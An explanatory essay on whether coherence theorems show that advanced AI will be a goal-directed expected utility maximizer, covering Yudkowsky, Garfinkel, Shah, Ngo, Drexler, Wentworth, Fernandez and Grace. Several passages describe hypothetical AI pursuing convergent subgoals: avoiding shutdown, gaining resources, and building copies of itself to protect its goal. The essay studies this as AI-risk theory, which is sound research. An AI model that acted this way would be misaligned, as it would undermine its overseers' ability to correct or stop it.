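# Garfinkel and Shah on why coherence theorems do not show that advanced AI will be a goal-directed maximizer

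## Yudkowsky's coherence argument and Garfinkel's charge against it

In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, overrated "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about AI from the mathematics of rational choice. Garfinkel thought these arguments have little or no bearing on how future AI systems will behave.

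Garfinkel's charge concerns an old question in AI safety, which is what anyone can know in advance about a machine more capable than its makers. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew his answer from economics. He argued that a capable machine will not waste what it wants, whatever that is, and that an agent that never does so behaves like an expected utility maximizer. An expected utility maximizer always makes the choice with the highest probability-weighted average utility, for some utility function and some probabilities. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the core of a coherence argument is that an entity whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory is liable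 to lose things it values.

The argument matters because much of the worry about advanced AI assumes that the AI will be goal-directed. People in this debate have no agreed formal definition of the term, but it roughly means that the AI will act to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances. If coherence arguments showed that capable AI will be goal-directed, there would be reason to worry about nearly any capable AI, however its makers built it.

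### Preferences over lotteries

Decision theorists use the word "lottery" for any option with uncertain results: a list of outcomes, each with its probability, where the probabilities add up to one. A coin flip between a slice of onion pizza and a slice of pineapple pizza is a lottery. So is a slice of onion pizza for certain, if a dull one. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when numbers can capture an agent's preferences over lotteries. Their answer consists of four axioms:

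- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some mixture of A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the probability goes to the same alternative C in both cases.

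The VNM theorem is their result that preferences satisfying these four axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. That is, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the sum of p × u(outcome) over all outcomes is higher for the first, where p is the outcome's probability in that lottery. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on a now-defunct explanatory wiki for which Yudkowsky wrote heavily, states the theorem in one sentence.

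An agent's utilities can be worked out from its preferences. Suppose an agent likes onion best, pineapple next and mushroom least, and we assign u(onion) = 1 and u(mushroom) = 0. By continuity, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between pineapple for certain and a gamble that gives onion with that probability and mushroom otherwise. If that probability is 0.6, then u(pineapple) = 0.6. The agent will therefore choose an even chance of pineapple or mushroom, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, over a 25% chance of onion with mushroom otherwise, which has an expected utility of 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Independence permits this calculation because it lets us replace the pineapple in a larger lottery with the gamble that the agent finds equally good. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding a million to each would not change the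 agent's choices.

The theorem shows that if an agent satisfies the axioms, the numbers exist. It does not show that an agent is worse off for breaking an axiom, and it gives no reason to think that any real agent, human or machine, satisfies them all. A coherence argument has to supply that reason.

### Paying to go in circles

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, begins with transitivity. The essay's pizza eater prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function fits these preferences, since u(onion) > u(pineapple) > u(mushroom) > u(onion) would require u(onion) to be larger than itself. Yudkowsky considers the objection that the pizza eater may not assign numbers to pizza, and that a mathematician's liking for tidy orderings is no criticism of anyone's taste. He answers it with a sequence of trades.

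The pizza eater is about to receive a slice of mushroom and pays one penny to have pineapple instead. Then comes an offer of onion in place of the pineapple, free of charge. Preferring onion, the pizza eater accepts. Last comes an offer of mushroom in place of the onion, also free, and the pizza eater accepts that too. In Yudkowsky's telling only the first swap costs anything. A seller who charged a penny every time would do three times as well:

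| Stage | Slice in hand | Pennies lost if only the first swap costs | Pennies lost if every swap costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | mushroom | 0 | 0 |
| First swap | pineapple | 1 | 1 |
| Second swap | onion | 1 | 2 |
| Third swap | mushroom | 1 | 3 |

A money pump is a series of trades like this one, in which the agent finds each trade acceptable but ends up back where it began, only poorer. The pizza eater has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better by the eater's own preferences. Here the alternative was to keep the mushroom slice and the penny.

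The words "by the agent's own preferences" are essential to the argument. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* runs the same loop through three Californian cities at $50 a taxi ride, for a total loss of $150. It states an assumption that the pizza story leaves in a footnote: alongside its muddled preferences about location, the agent has a coherent preference for money, or for something money can buy. Without that preference, the agent has travelled in a circle but lost nothing it wanted. Yudkowsky's footnote makes the assumption look mild by letting the penny stand for the time the agent wastes on pointless swaps, which it could have used to get something else it wanted.

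Independence takes more work. For this Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox, a well-known finding about how people choose between gambles. Offered (1A) $1 million for certain or (1B) a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. When the choice is between (2A) an even chance of $1 million and (2B) $5 million with a probability of 45%, most take 2B. No utility function allows both choices. Preferring 1A means that

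u($1M) > 0.9 × u($5M) + 0.1 × u($0).

Halve both sides, add 0.5 × u($0) to each, and the result is

0.5 × u($1M) + 0.5 × u($0) > 0.45 × u($5M) + 0.55 × u($0),

which is a preference for 2A. The second pair of gambles is just the first pair with a coin flip in front of it, and independence forbids the coin flip from reversing the choice.

To show how the inconsistency can lose money, Yudkowsky imagines a switch with settings A and B, currently at A. A coin flip will decide whether the player gets nothing or plays a gamble from the first pair, 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the flip, the player is in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, prefers 2B, and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then allows the game to go ahead, the player is choosing between 1A and 1B, prefers 1A, and pays a second penny to move the switch back. The player would have done better to leave the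 switch alone, saving two cents if the game goes ahead and one if it doesn't.

Yudkowsky applies the same argument to beliefs. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Yudkowsky offers this person 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. The person values the offer at (0.6 + 0.7) × 0.8 = 1.04 apples and accepts it, but gets only 0.8 apples back whichever way the coin lands.

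Yudkowsky says that these examples are illustrations and that the theorems themselves are harder. The essay never mentions the VNM theorem. For the claim that an agent must weight its utilities by probabilities, it cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky admits to not knowing how to reduce to a simple demonstration. The VNM theorem assumes probabilities and derives a utility function, whereas Wald's theorem, in Arbital's summary, assumes a utility function and derives the probabilities: any strategy for acting on observations that is not dominated can be viewed as starting from a consistent set of prior beliefs and updating them by Bayes's rule. Yudkowsky's case rests on the number of such results that lead to expected utility, and on the lack of any rival theory with comparable support. Neither the pizza example nor the switch example gives a reason for completeness,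 the axiom that later critics attacked.

### From capability to coherence

Money pumps concern agents in general. To reach advanced AI, Yudkowsky needs premises about how such systems come to exist, and the Arbital pages supply them. With the 2017 essay they make up an argument in five steps:

1. An AI powerful enough to matter to humanity's survival will have undergone strong and general optimization, from the process that made it or from its own efforts at self-improvement.
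2. An agent whose choices do not fit any utility function and any consistent probabilities follows a dominated strategy somewhere.
3. Strong and general optimization tends to remove dominated behaviour wherever a better alternative is cheap to compute.
4. If humans can predict a particular incoherence in advance, the AI can find it cheaply too; and if it is costly enough for humans to notice, it is worth the AI's while to remove.
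5. So humans should not expect to be able to name in advance any incoherence in such an AI, and should reason about it as if it had consistent probabilities and a consistent utility function.

Yudkowsky and alexei (2015) support step 1 in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*. They argue that it is enough if either the practical ways of producing a powerful mind already involve heavy optimization, or a mind that reaches a certain level of power will go on to optimize itself. Their example of an exception is a system that gets its power by running known algorithms with enormous computation and somehow cannot modify itself or build other agents.

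Step 3 requires only that the AI, its programmers or its training process treat the particular loss as a problem. The AI need not know any decision theory. A planner that notices it has spent $150 on taxis to get nowhere will try to stop. A system trained by trial and error will earn more reward once it stops, and programmers who see the money being wasted will fix the fault themselves. The word "general" matters, though, because Arbital concedes that the argument would have a gap if optimization were strong enough to produce a powerful mind but failed to detect some particular form of incoherence, and the resulting mind also tolerated that fault in itself.

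The fourth step explains why the title of the Arbital page uses the cautious word "appear". No agent with finite computing power can be perfectly coherent. Arbital gives the example of an agent that estimates the probability that a mathematical statement is true, and later the probability that the statement and a helpful lemma are both true. The second estimate may be higher because thinking about the lemma makes the statement look more provable, even though two claims can never be jointly more probable than one of them alone. A strong AI will still make mistakes of this sort. The argument claims only that humans won't be able to foresee them, since the AI could correct any mistake simple enough for a human to predict. Arbital makes an exception for incoherences that don't harm the agent, since it would have no reason to use resources to remove them.

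Arbital lists further exceptions. The space of possible minds is large, so the argument probably doesn't apply to some highly optimized designs. There might also be a better decision theory than expected utility that humans have not found. The page advises that no plan for building AI safely should depend on the AI becoming coherent. Step 5 is therefore a default expectation with stated exceptions, which is weaker than the claim that a rational agent must maximize utility.

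Coherence also does not determine what the utility function contains. Yudkowsky explicitly says in his essay that it leaves open which things an agent should value, and how much.

### The 2016 talk

As evidence that Yudkowsky put great weight on the argument, Garfinkel points to an introduction to AI risk from 2016. The description fits *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*, a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford University on 5 May 2016. The talk's first topic is the coherence argument, under the heading "Coherent decisions imply a utility function". Yudkowsky gave a shorter version at New York University that October.

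According to MIRI's abridged transcript of *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky opened with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and dismissed them because they are not a utility function, "and what we need is a utility function." He then gave three examples. Two were the loop through the Californian cities, now by Uber, and the Allais switch. The other was a hospital administrator with $1.2 million to divide among expenses such as a child's liver transplant and the upkeep of a scanner. If no rearrangement of the money would save more lives, there must be some figure X such that the administrator bought everything costing less than $X per life saved and nothing costing more.

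The administrator need not have X in mind. The 2017 essay, which uses a similar case, explains that if an administrator accepts every option under $500,000 a life and refuses every option over $600,000, with nothing on offer in between, the behaviour is as consistent with a price of $510,000 as with one of $590,000. The argument establishes that an observer can describe the behaviour using a price. The talk likewise concludes that once agents are advanced enough to have lost most of their self-defeating habits, they will behave as if they had consistent utility functions and probabilities. Yudkowsky told the audience that this justifies talking about future agents in terms of utility functions rather than the learning methods that produce them.

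Yudkowsky then applied this idea in the talk to an imagined robot with a utility function of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot keeps pouring after the cauldron is full, because a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron is better than a 99.9% chance. It also builds other robots in case something happens to it. Later in the talk, he made the general point that agents with very different final goals will share convergent instrumental subgoals, which are aims that help with most final goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. He compared this to a traveller who starts by taking a car to the airport whether the destination is Toronto or Tokyo.

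Between the hospital example and the cauldron example, Yudkowsky makes an inference he does not argue for. The coherence argument shows that some utility function describes an agent's behaviour from outside. The robot in the cauldron example has a particular, very simple utility function about the state of one object, and it calculates which action will score highest. Rohin Shah's objection, on which Garfinkel relies, is to the inference from the first kind of utility function to the second, and it would apply even if all five steps from capability to coherence were sound.

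### Garfinkel's charge

Garfinkel made the charge in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, published on 19 June 2022, that is mainly about deference to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had begun to say in public that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought that many people, especially newcomers, were taking this on trust. Garfinkel argues that they should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject at length. As evidence, Garfinkel lists cases in which, as Garfinkel sees it, Yudkowsky was dramatic and overconfident, but calls the list cherry-picked and says that a fuller survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky.

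Garfinkel lists coherence arguments fifth, under "Somewhat disputable examples", separately from the cases Garfinkel regards as fairly clear-cut. Garfinkel defines them as arguments "that draw implications from the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem" and says that some arguments for AI risk began to rely heavily on them in the mid-2010s. The example is Yudkowsky's 2016 introductory talk, and Garfinkel thinks it is fair to guess that it contained what Yudkowsky considered the strongest concise arguments available. Garfinkel adds that, based on later analysis, such arguments seem to have "either no or very limited implications" for predicting how future AI will behave.

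Garfinkel cites Shah for that analysis and thinks his objection is correct. He also cites similar objections by Richard Ngo and Eric Drexler. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo found Shah "broadly correct" but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. In a later note, Ngo stood by the broad thrust of his post but had lost confidence in the two definitions it used.

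Garfinkel simplifies by tying the arguments to the VNM theorem. Arbital names the theorem first among the results that lead to expected utility, but Yudkowsky's fullest essay on the case relies instead on money pumps and on Wald. A reader who takes Garfinkel's definition literally could conclude that a flaw in the theorem's four axioms would refute Yudkowsky's argument, but the part of that argument about AI consists of claims about optimization.

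The charge also makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the argument is weak, for which Garfinkel defers to the critics, and the second is that Yudkowsky thought it was strong. The order of topics in a talk is fair evidence for the second claim but not conclusive, since a speaker may begin with utility functions because the rest of the talk needs the vocabulary. The caveats on Arbital suggest that Yudkowsky had a more guarded view of the steps up to coherence. They are less useful as evidence of his view of the cauldron example, because none of them concerns the step from having a utility function to pursuing a goal.

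Garfinkel argues that if the critique is valid, Yudkowsky significantly overestimated the strength of an argument for AI risk. He grants that the significance of this charge depends on how valid the reader finds the critique, and that he does not know what share of alignment researchers agree with him. He knows of at least one prominent researcher whom the critique convinced, and has the impression that people no longer make coherence arguments very often, which "perhaps suggests" that the critics have had an effect. This evidence is thin, and he presents it tentatively. He does not restate the critique, but urges readers with the time and energy to reflect on it themselves.

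## Why maximizing some utility function does not make a system goal-directed

Rohin Shah, then at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, accepted most of Yudkowsky's argument in a December 2018 post. He agreed that humans should not expect to spot an exploitable inconsistency in an agent much smarter than themselves, and that this is a reason to model such an agent as an expected utility maximizer. He objected to the next inference, that the agent will pursue goals.

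His objection has two premises: any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function, and some behaviour is not goal-directed. If both are true, we can't infer that a system is goal-directed just because it maximizes expected utility, since a system with no goals could do so too.

### A utility function for every policy

Shah supports the first premise with a construction. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every course of events so far. A universe-history is a complete course of events, including every action the agent takes, as opposed to the state of the world at one moment. Take any policy that involves no randomness, and define utility over universe-histories like this:

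U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one the policy would take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1. No history scores higher, so the policy maximizes expected utility.

Shah's best-known example is a robot that only twitches. Suppose it has two possible actions, twitching and recharging its battery, and exists for two time steps. There are four possible histories:

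| First action | Second action | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| twitch | twitch | 1 |
| twitch | recharge | 0 |
| recharge | twitch | 0 |
| recharge | recharge | 0 |

At each of the two steps, twitching keeps a utility of 1 possible and recharging rules it out. Always twitching remains optimal when there are chance events. If a coin flip decides whether the lights go out between the two steps, there are eight histories, and the two in which the robot twitches both times have a utility of 1. Always twitching then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, which is the maximum.

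*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had already used a construction of this kind to show that a reward function without dangerous incentives exists, provided that well-behaved histories are possible at all. That version, like the one above, scores the whole history. Shah's original gives the agent a point at every step where it does what the policy would do, which works if the agent runs forever but can fail if its actions affect how long it runs. Suppose that twitching now would end the robot's run, while recharging once would allow ten twitches afterward. The robot would get 1 point for twitching now and 10 for recharging first, so a maximizer would recharge, which the real robot never does. Scoring whole histories avoids this problem.

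Shah's twitching robot need not have a goal. It could be a random number generator wired to some motors. If it breaks down, it stops moving and does nothing about it, and the utility function that fits its behaviour gives 1 to a history in which it breaks down at exactly that moment. An observer writes this function down afterwards, and the robot does not use it to choose its movements. A robot that did have the goal of making many future twitches would be dangerous, because it would guard its power supply to keep twitching.

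Shah thinks the VNM theorem does tell an agent how to act if it already has probabilities and a complete, consistent ranking of outcomes, but that this advice is not very interesting when the outcomes are universe-histories. He later added a thought experiment about a universe with no chance in it and an AI that can predict everything. If advanced AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous there too. But the AI there has no use for probabilities, and nearly all that remains of the theorem is transitivity, the rule against circular preferences. Shah finds it incredible that anyone could derive a catastrophe from that.

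### The traveller who goes in a circle

The construction also changes whether falling for Yudkowsky's money pumps counts as a dominated strategy. For example, a traveller who spends $150 going from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley and back to San Francisco, is following a dominated strategy if they care only about which city they are in and how much money they have.

The traveller's utility function can instead be defined over histories, with 1 for the round trip and 0 for everything else. Staying at home with the $150 scores 0, so it is no longer a better alternative, and each fare buys a leg of the journey that the traveller wants. Its preferences are also no longer circular, because they now rank four different outcomes in a consistent order. It prefers being in San Jose after leaving San Francisco to never having left, prefers going on to Berkeley to that, and most prefers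 being back in San Francisco after the tour. People who buy tickets for a sightseeing bus behave in much the same way, and we don't consider them irrational.

Philosophers call this fine individuation, which means counting two outcomes as different whenever anything about them differs, including how they came about. They have long seen that it threatens to make the axioms trivial. On this view, a person who chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday has not revealed a circular preference, because Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y are different outcomes.

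The money pump still works against an agent that cares only about cities and cash. But that is a substantial assumption about what the agent values, and it doesn't follow from the theorems.

### Behaviour without a goal

Shah's second premise, that some behaviour is not goal-directed, is harder to pin down because he has no formal definition of "goal-directed" and admits that he relies on "fuzzy intuitions" to decide what counts. In an earlier post, he treated an agent as goal-directed if it searches over its possible actions for the best one by some measure. The twitching robot does no such search, and neither does an agent that always takes the option labelled "A" or one that follows a policy randomly generated in advance. There is no particular way to exploit any of them, and it is hard even to say what exploiting them would mean, since they don't seem to want anything.

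The worry is about intelligent machines, and none of these agents looks intelligent. Shah replies that they could be in principle. The twitching robot might contain a model of the world good enough to work out how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, with no connection between the model and the motors. Someone who insists that this is not intelligence probably defines intelligence to include pursuing goals. In that case, Shah asks whether people could build something equally useful that is not "intelligent" in this sense.

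Nobody would build such a robot. Shah agrees "wholeheartedly", and much of the later disagreement depends on this concession. But the reasons nobody would build it concern engineers, markets and training methods. They may be very good reasons, but they don't depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. AI Impacts likewise concludes that coherence arguments cannot rule out behaviour without goals, because they rule out no behaviour at all.

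Shah's objection removes one reason to expect advanced AI to have goals. It does not affect any other reasons, so it does not show that advanced AI will lack goals. He also makes an exception for a system that contains an explicit utility function and calculates with it. Such a function would have to be fairly simple to fit inside a machine, and he expects that maximizing a simple function would usually produce goal-directed behaviour. Yudkowsky's cauldron-filling robot is a system of this kind, so Shah does not dispute how it behaves, but he denies that coherence gives any reason to expect such a robot.

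### What the argument for instrumental subgoals needs

People fear expected utility maximizers largely because of convergent instrumental subgoals. Shah points out that Stephen Omohundro, who wrote an early and influential account of these subgoals, began by defining an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Omohundro then argued that such a system would turn its goals into a utility function and protect that function. He argued from goals to expected utility, and Shah objects that people have been making the reverse inference, from expected utility to goals.

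A robot with a low battery shows why the direction matters. Suppose its utility depends only on how things stand at the end of the day, and it wants a parcel delivered, a clean floor, or a typed letter. For any of these goals, it should recharge first, because a flat battery would stop it from succeeding. Recharging is a convergent subgoal because these utility functions depend on the result, not on how the robot achieves it, and a charged battery makes the result more likely. In the twitching robot's table, by contrast, recharging at either step reduces the utility to 0. That robot gets utility only by performing a fixed series of movements, so extra resources are worthless to it.

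So the argument requires a restricted kind of utility function over outcomes, in which resources help and the agent's own movements matter mainly for what they bring about. Most goals that people would think of giving a machine are of this kind, but coherence theorems apply equally to utility functions that are not.

Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to disaster. If the function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, one slight error would be to assign 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, which would be bad but not catastrophic. The errors people worry about involve broad concepts, such as what counts as human welfare, and they are dangerous in a system that already pursues a goal framed in those concepts.

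### Ngo's two definitions

One might try to save the coherence argument by forbidding utility functions over histories. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo tried to find a definition of "coherent behaviour" that would make the claim that advanced AI will display it both precise and informative. The VNM axioms don't provide one, because they concern an agent's hypothetical preferences between lotteries at a single time, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about what an observer sees an agent do over time.

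On Ngo's first definition, outcomes are momentary states of the universe. An agent is coherent if there is some way of assigning a fixed worth to each state such that the agent always takes the action leading to the highest expected value, where

value of a state = the state's own worth + the expected value of the best course of action from there.

The traveller who pays to go in a circle looks incoherent by this standard, as Yudkowsky intended. But the definition also rules out some sensible goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for the next thousand years. Nobody could tell from a snapshot of the universe whether the author had succeeded, since the records of earlier readings may be lost or forged. Shah suggested another case to Ngo, a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song and would not be satisfied with playing the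 last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo thinks that people who care about keeping promises or acting virtuously are also better described as caring about histories.

Besides being too narrow about what an agent may want, the first definition is too loose to test what the agent does. The traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because it is older and remembers the trip. If those differences count, each of its choices was between new states, and no series of choices can prove it incoherent. Ngo gives the example of someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later. We would normally call that inconsistent, but strictly speaking the second offer was of an ice cream plus the memory of having refused one.

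Ngo later found two more ways for an agent to pass the test whatever it does. It might be indifferent between all states, so that every action is equally good. Or it might have started with strange beliefs that made its actions sensible, and an observer who sees only a limited number of actions can always find such beliefs.

The second definition treats whole histories as the outcomes. It can accommodate the author and the musician, but it fails for the reason Shah gives. Whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that behaviour above everything else the agent could have done, so no observed behaviour is incoherent.

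An obvious repair is to count a difference between states only if humans find it important, and to exclude strange beliefs and too much indifference. Ngo answers that the theorems don't determine which differences are important, so they no longer support the repaired claim. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He seems right about the theorems, but a rough, informal kind of coherence might still predict something, as several of Shah's critics argue.

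### Drexler's trivial agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) observes that an agent violates the VNM conditions only if its choices fit no possible utility function, and that violating them can be very hard. An agent satisfies them if it never acts, if it values all outcomes equally, or if it acts only once and so has no second choice that could be inconsistent with the first.

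These cases are a little contrived. Drexler's example of a translation system is better than the twitching robot because people want such a system. It takes in one piece of text and returns another. More knowledge and better reasoning improve its translations, and the argument does not depend on any limit to this improvement. But the system applies a fixed function, which cannot violate the VNM conditions. It satisfies them trivially, which gives no reason to think that it plans for anything beyond the text it is given. Drexler proposes more broadly that advanced AI could consist of many such services, each with a bounded task. He does not regard this as a guarantee of safety, and warns that people could unintentionally create troublesome agents by combining services.

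### Shah's other reasons to expect goals

In a companion post, Shah reviewed reasons other than the coherence theorems for expecting goal-directed AI, and found some of them good. The main one is economic. People have goals and will build AI to serve them, and once a system is much more capable than its owner, the owner does best to leave most decisions to it. Goal-directed search can also find solutions that no human would have thought of. Shah's example is move 37, a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

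He gave less weight to the fact that humans, the one clear case of general intelligence, have goals. That is a sample of one, or a few more if octopuses count, and all of them evolved. He was puzzled by the suggestion that engineers should prefer goal-directed systems because they are predictable. One can predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game without predicting his moves, but if one predicts that a goal-directed AI will cause a catastrophe, its predictability is a poor reason to build it.

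The argument from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, has become stronger since Shah wrote. He thought reinforcement learning was the most likely route to AI that outperforms humans, and its mathematics describes an agent maximizing reward over the long run. But the systems of the time mostly repeated what had worked in training, and they learned in short episodes. Training a system to do a chief executive's job by trial and error would take many episodes, each as long as a career. Shah later came to think plain reinforcement learning was more likely to produce very capable AI, so he became more inclined to expect goal-directed systems. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the dominant technique for training AI agents, one that "encodes an objective explicitly", though nobody yet has a theory that predicts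 from an agent's training which utility function it will in effect maximize.

Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, thought it quite likely that superintelligent AI would be goal-directed by default. The practical value of his objection was that this is "not set in stone", as it would be if it followed from a theorem, and so researchers had reason to look for other designs. He suggested three:

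- A system that carries out requests in ordinary language and has enough common sense to know, for instance, that its users don't want it to stop them from changing their minds.
- A corrigible system, meaning roughly one that helps people to correct it or shut it down. For this he relied on the work of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.
- Drexler's collection of services. One service might spend an hour drawing up a long-term plan, and another might spend an hour carrying out the next step and leave instructions for its successor.

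One could describe each of these as maximizing a single utility function, for example by giving the first system the goal of following orders without doing anything people would call crazy. Shah did not want those versions, because they bring back the danger of getting the function slightly wrong. He hoped for systems whose good behaviour comes from the way they reason, but said he did not know how to build them. A commenter on the post objected that goal-directed agents are economically efficient "for free", whereas any alternative must achieve both efficiency and safety, and competition might push it back towards goal-directedness. Shah mostly agreed but was more optimistic about the alternatives, hoping that developers who understood the risk of catastrophe would count it against goal-directed agents.

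## Defences of the coherence argument, and what Garfinkel conceded

Most people who defended Yudkowsky's argument after Shah's post accepted that the twitching robot maximizes some utility function. They disagreed about how much follows from this, and several thought Shah's readers had drawn a stronger conclusion than Shah had.

### Wentworth on resources

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay contains several agents that are not expected utility maximizers, which should be impossible if everything is one. Wentworth argues that such agents are possible because Yudkowsky's examples fix in advance what the agent can waste.

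On Wentworth's reading, coherence theorems concern agents that have resources, such as money or energy, and generally want more of them. We can then infer that an agent prefers X to Y if it spends resources to get from Y to X. If it could have reached the same outcome with fewer resources however events turned out, it has wasted resources and is not an expected utility maximizer. The traveller who pays $150 to go in a circle fails this test unless we count the trip itself as something the traveller wants, which Wentworth calls a trivial notion of an outcome.

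Wentworth also thinks that critics pay too much attention to the VNM theorem, on which Yudkowsky's essay doesn't rely. Yudkowsky wrote in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that the theorems form "a very large family" and that he did not know even 5% of the variants. (Elliott Thornley denies, in *There are no coherence theorems*, that any of them has the content people attribute to it.)

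Shah replied that he was about 98% confident no other theorem would change his objection. He agreed that coherence restricts an AI's behaviour if the AI has resources, doesn't care how it uses them, and cares about other things it can get with them. But these are assumptions about the AI, and he had been arguing against people who assumed only that it was intelligent. The assumptions may be easy to make for a particular system. Wentworth's example was an E. coli bacterium searching for food, and Shah accepted that the theorems have real content in such cases. Wentworth called this a fair answer, though he still thought many readers had come away believing coherence arguments are much harder to apply to real systems than they are.

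The assumption about resources is a problem for anyone who argues from coherence to danger. Wentworth admits that it isn't part of the theorems, and he supports it by appealing to convergent instrumental subgoals. In Yudkowsky's talk, however, these subgoals came at the end of the argument. If we need the subgoals at the start to justify applying the theorems, we can't also use the theorems as our reason for expecting the subgoals.

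### Fernandez on the best description

Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument "technically sound" but thought it missed a connection. It means nothing that we can model a system as an expected utility maximizer, but it means a lot if this is the best way to model it. Fernandez gives two conditions:

- If the best way for you to predict a system is to model it as an expected utility maximizer, with some particular utility function and beliefs, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you.
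- If the shortest program that predicts a system's behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected utility maximizer, its behaviour is goal-directed. The choice of programming language can change the lengths, but only by a fixed amount.

"Best" here means quick and simple as well as accurate. One could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is far quicker to ask what one would do to win. The twitching robot, by contrast, can be predicted perfectly by a program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that models the whole universe, assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the robot does and then searches for the best action would be much longer and no more accurate.

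Shah replied that this proves too much, because the best model many of his relatives have of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. His objection works against the condition about what seems goal-directed to an observer, but not against the one about the shortest program, since a program's length doesn't depend on what the observer knows. A reply to Shah added that the definition should cover mice too, and that a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it becomes a more powerful optimizer.

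Another commenter raised a more practical difficulty. To check whether a proposed AI meets the condition, we would have to work out how the AI behaves and compare this with what various maximizers would do. By then we could probably tell directly whether the AI would deceive us.

Shah thought the post was compatible with his own, because he wanted people to base arguments for AI risk on goal-directedness, as Fernandez had. The condition identifies which systems to worry about, but leaves open whether capable AI will be among them. Fernandez thought that most systems more intelligent than us would meet it, and left the argument for another post.

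### Grace on pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, tried to supply a reason. She reconstructs the original argument as saying that whatever an agent cares about, it does best to put consistent numbers on those things and maximize their expected sum, so advanced AI will tend to become goal-directed. On this argument, highly capable goal-directed agents are dangerous because they will be better than we are at getting what they want, and they may not want what we want.

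Grace replies that Shah's objection is about logical possibility, but probability is what matters. A pressure can make some behaviour rare without ruling it out.

Grace argues that an agent can be under pressure to change even though every agent already looks coherent from outside under some utility function. Her example is Assistant-Bot, which buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 would have bought. An observer could suppose that Assistant-Bot wanted exactly this sequence, or that it likes agreeing to things. But if it actually wants its owner to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, then it is losing something it wants and has a reason to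 change.

Grace thinks such pressure could act in three ways: the agent might reform itself, its makers or its training might correct it, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. She has two reasons for expecting the result to be more goal-directed. First, reform will probably leave an agent close to where it began. An agent that is vague about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting something unrelated, such as to ride a dolphin, or to want one exact sequence of purchases for its own sake. Second, a less wasteful agent makes more progress toward whatever it is pursuing, much as a company gets further with one plan than by cycling through three chief executives with different plans.

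She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans still make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. If a system has nothing like preferences, the argument may not apply to it, although its makers would still have a reason to fix it when it wasted their money.

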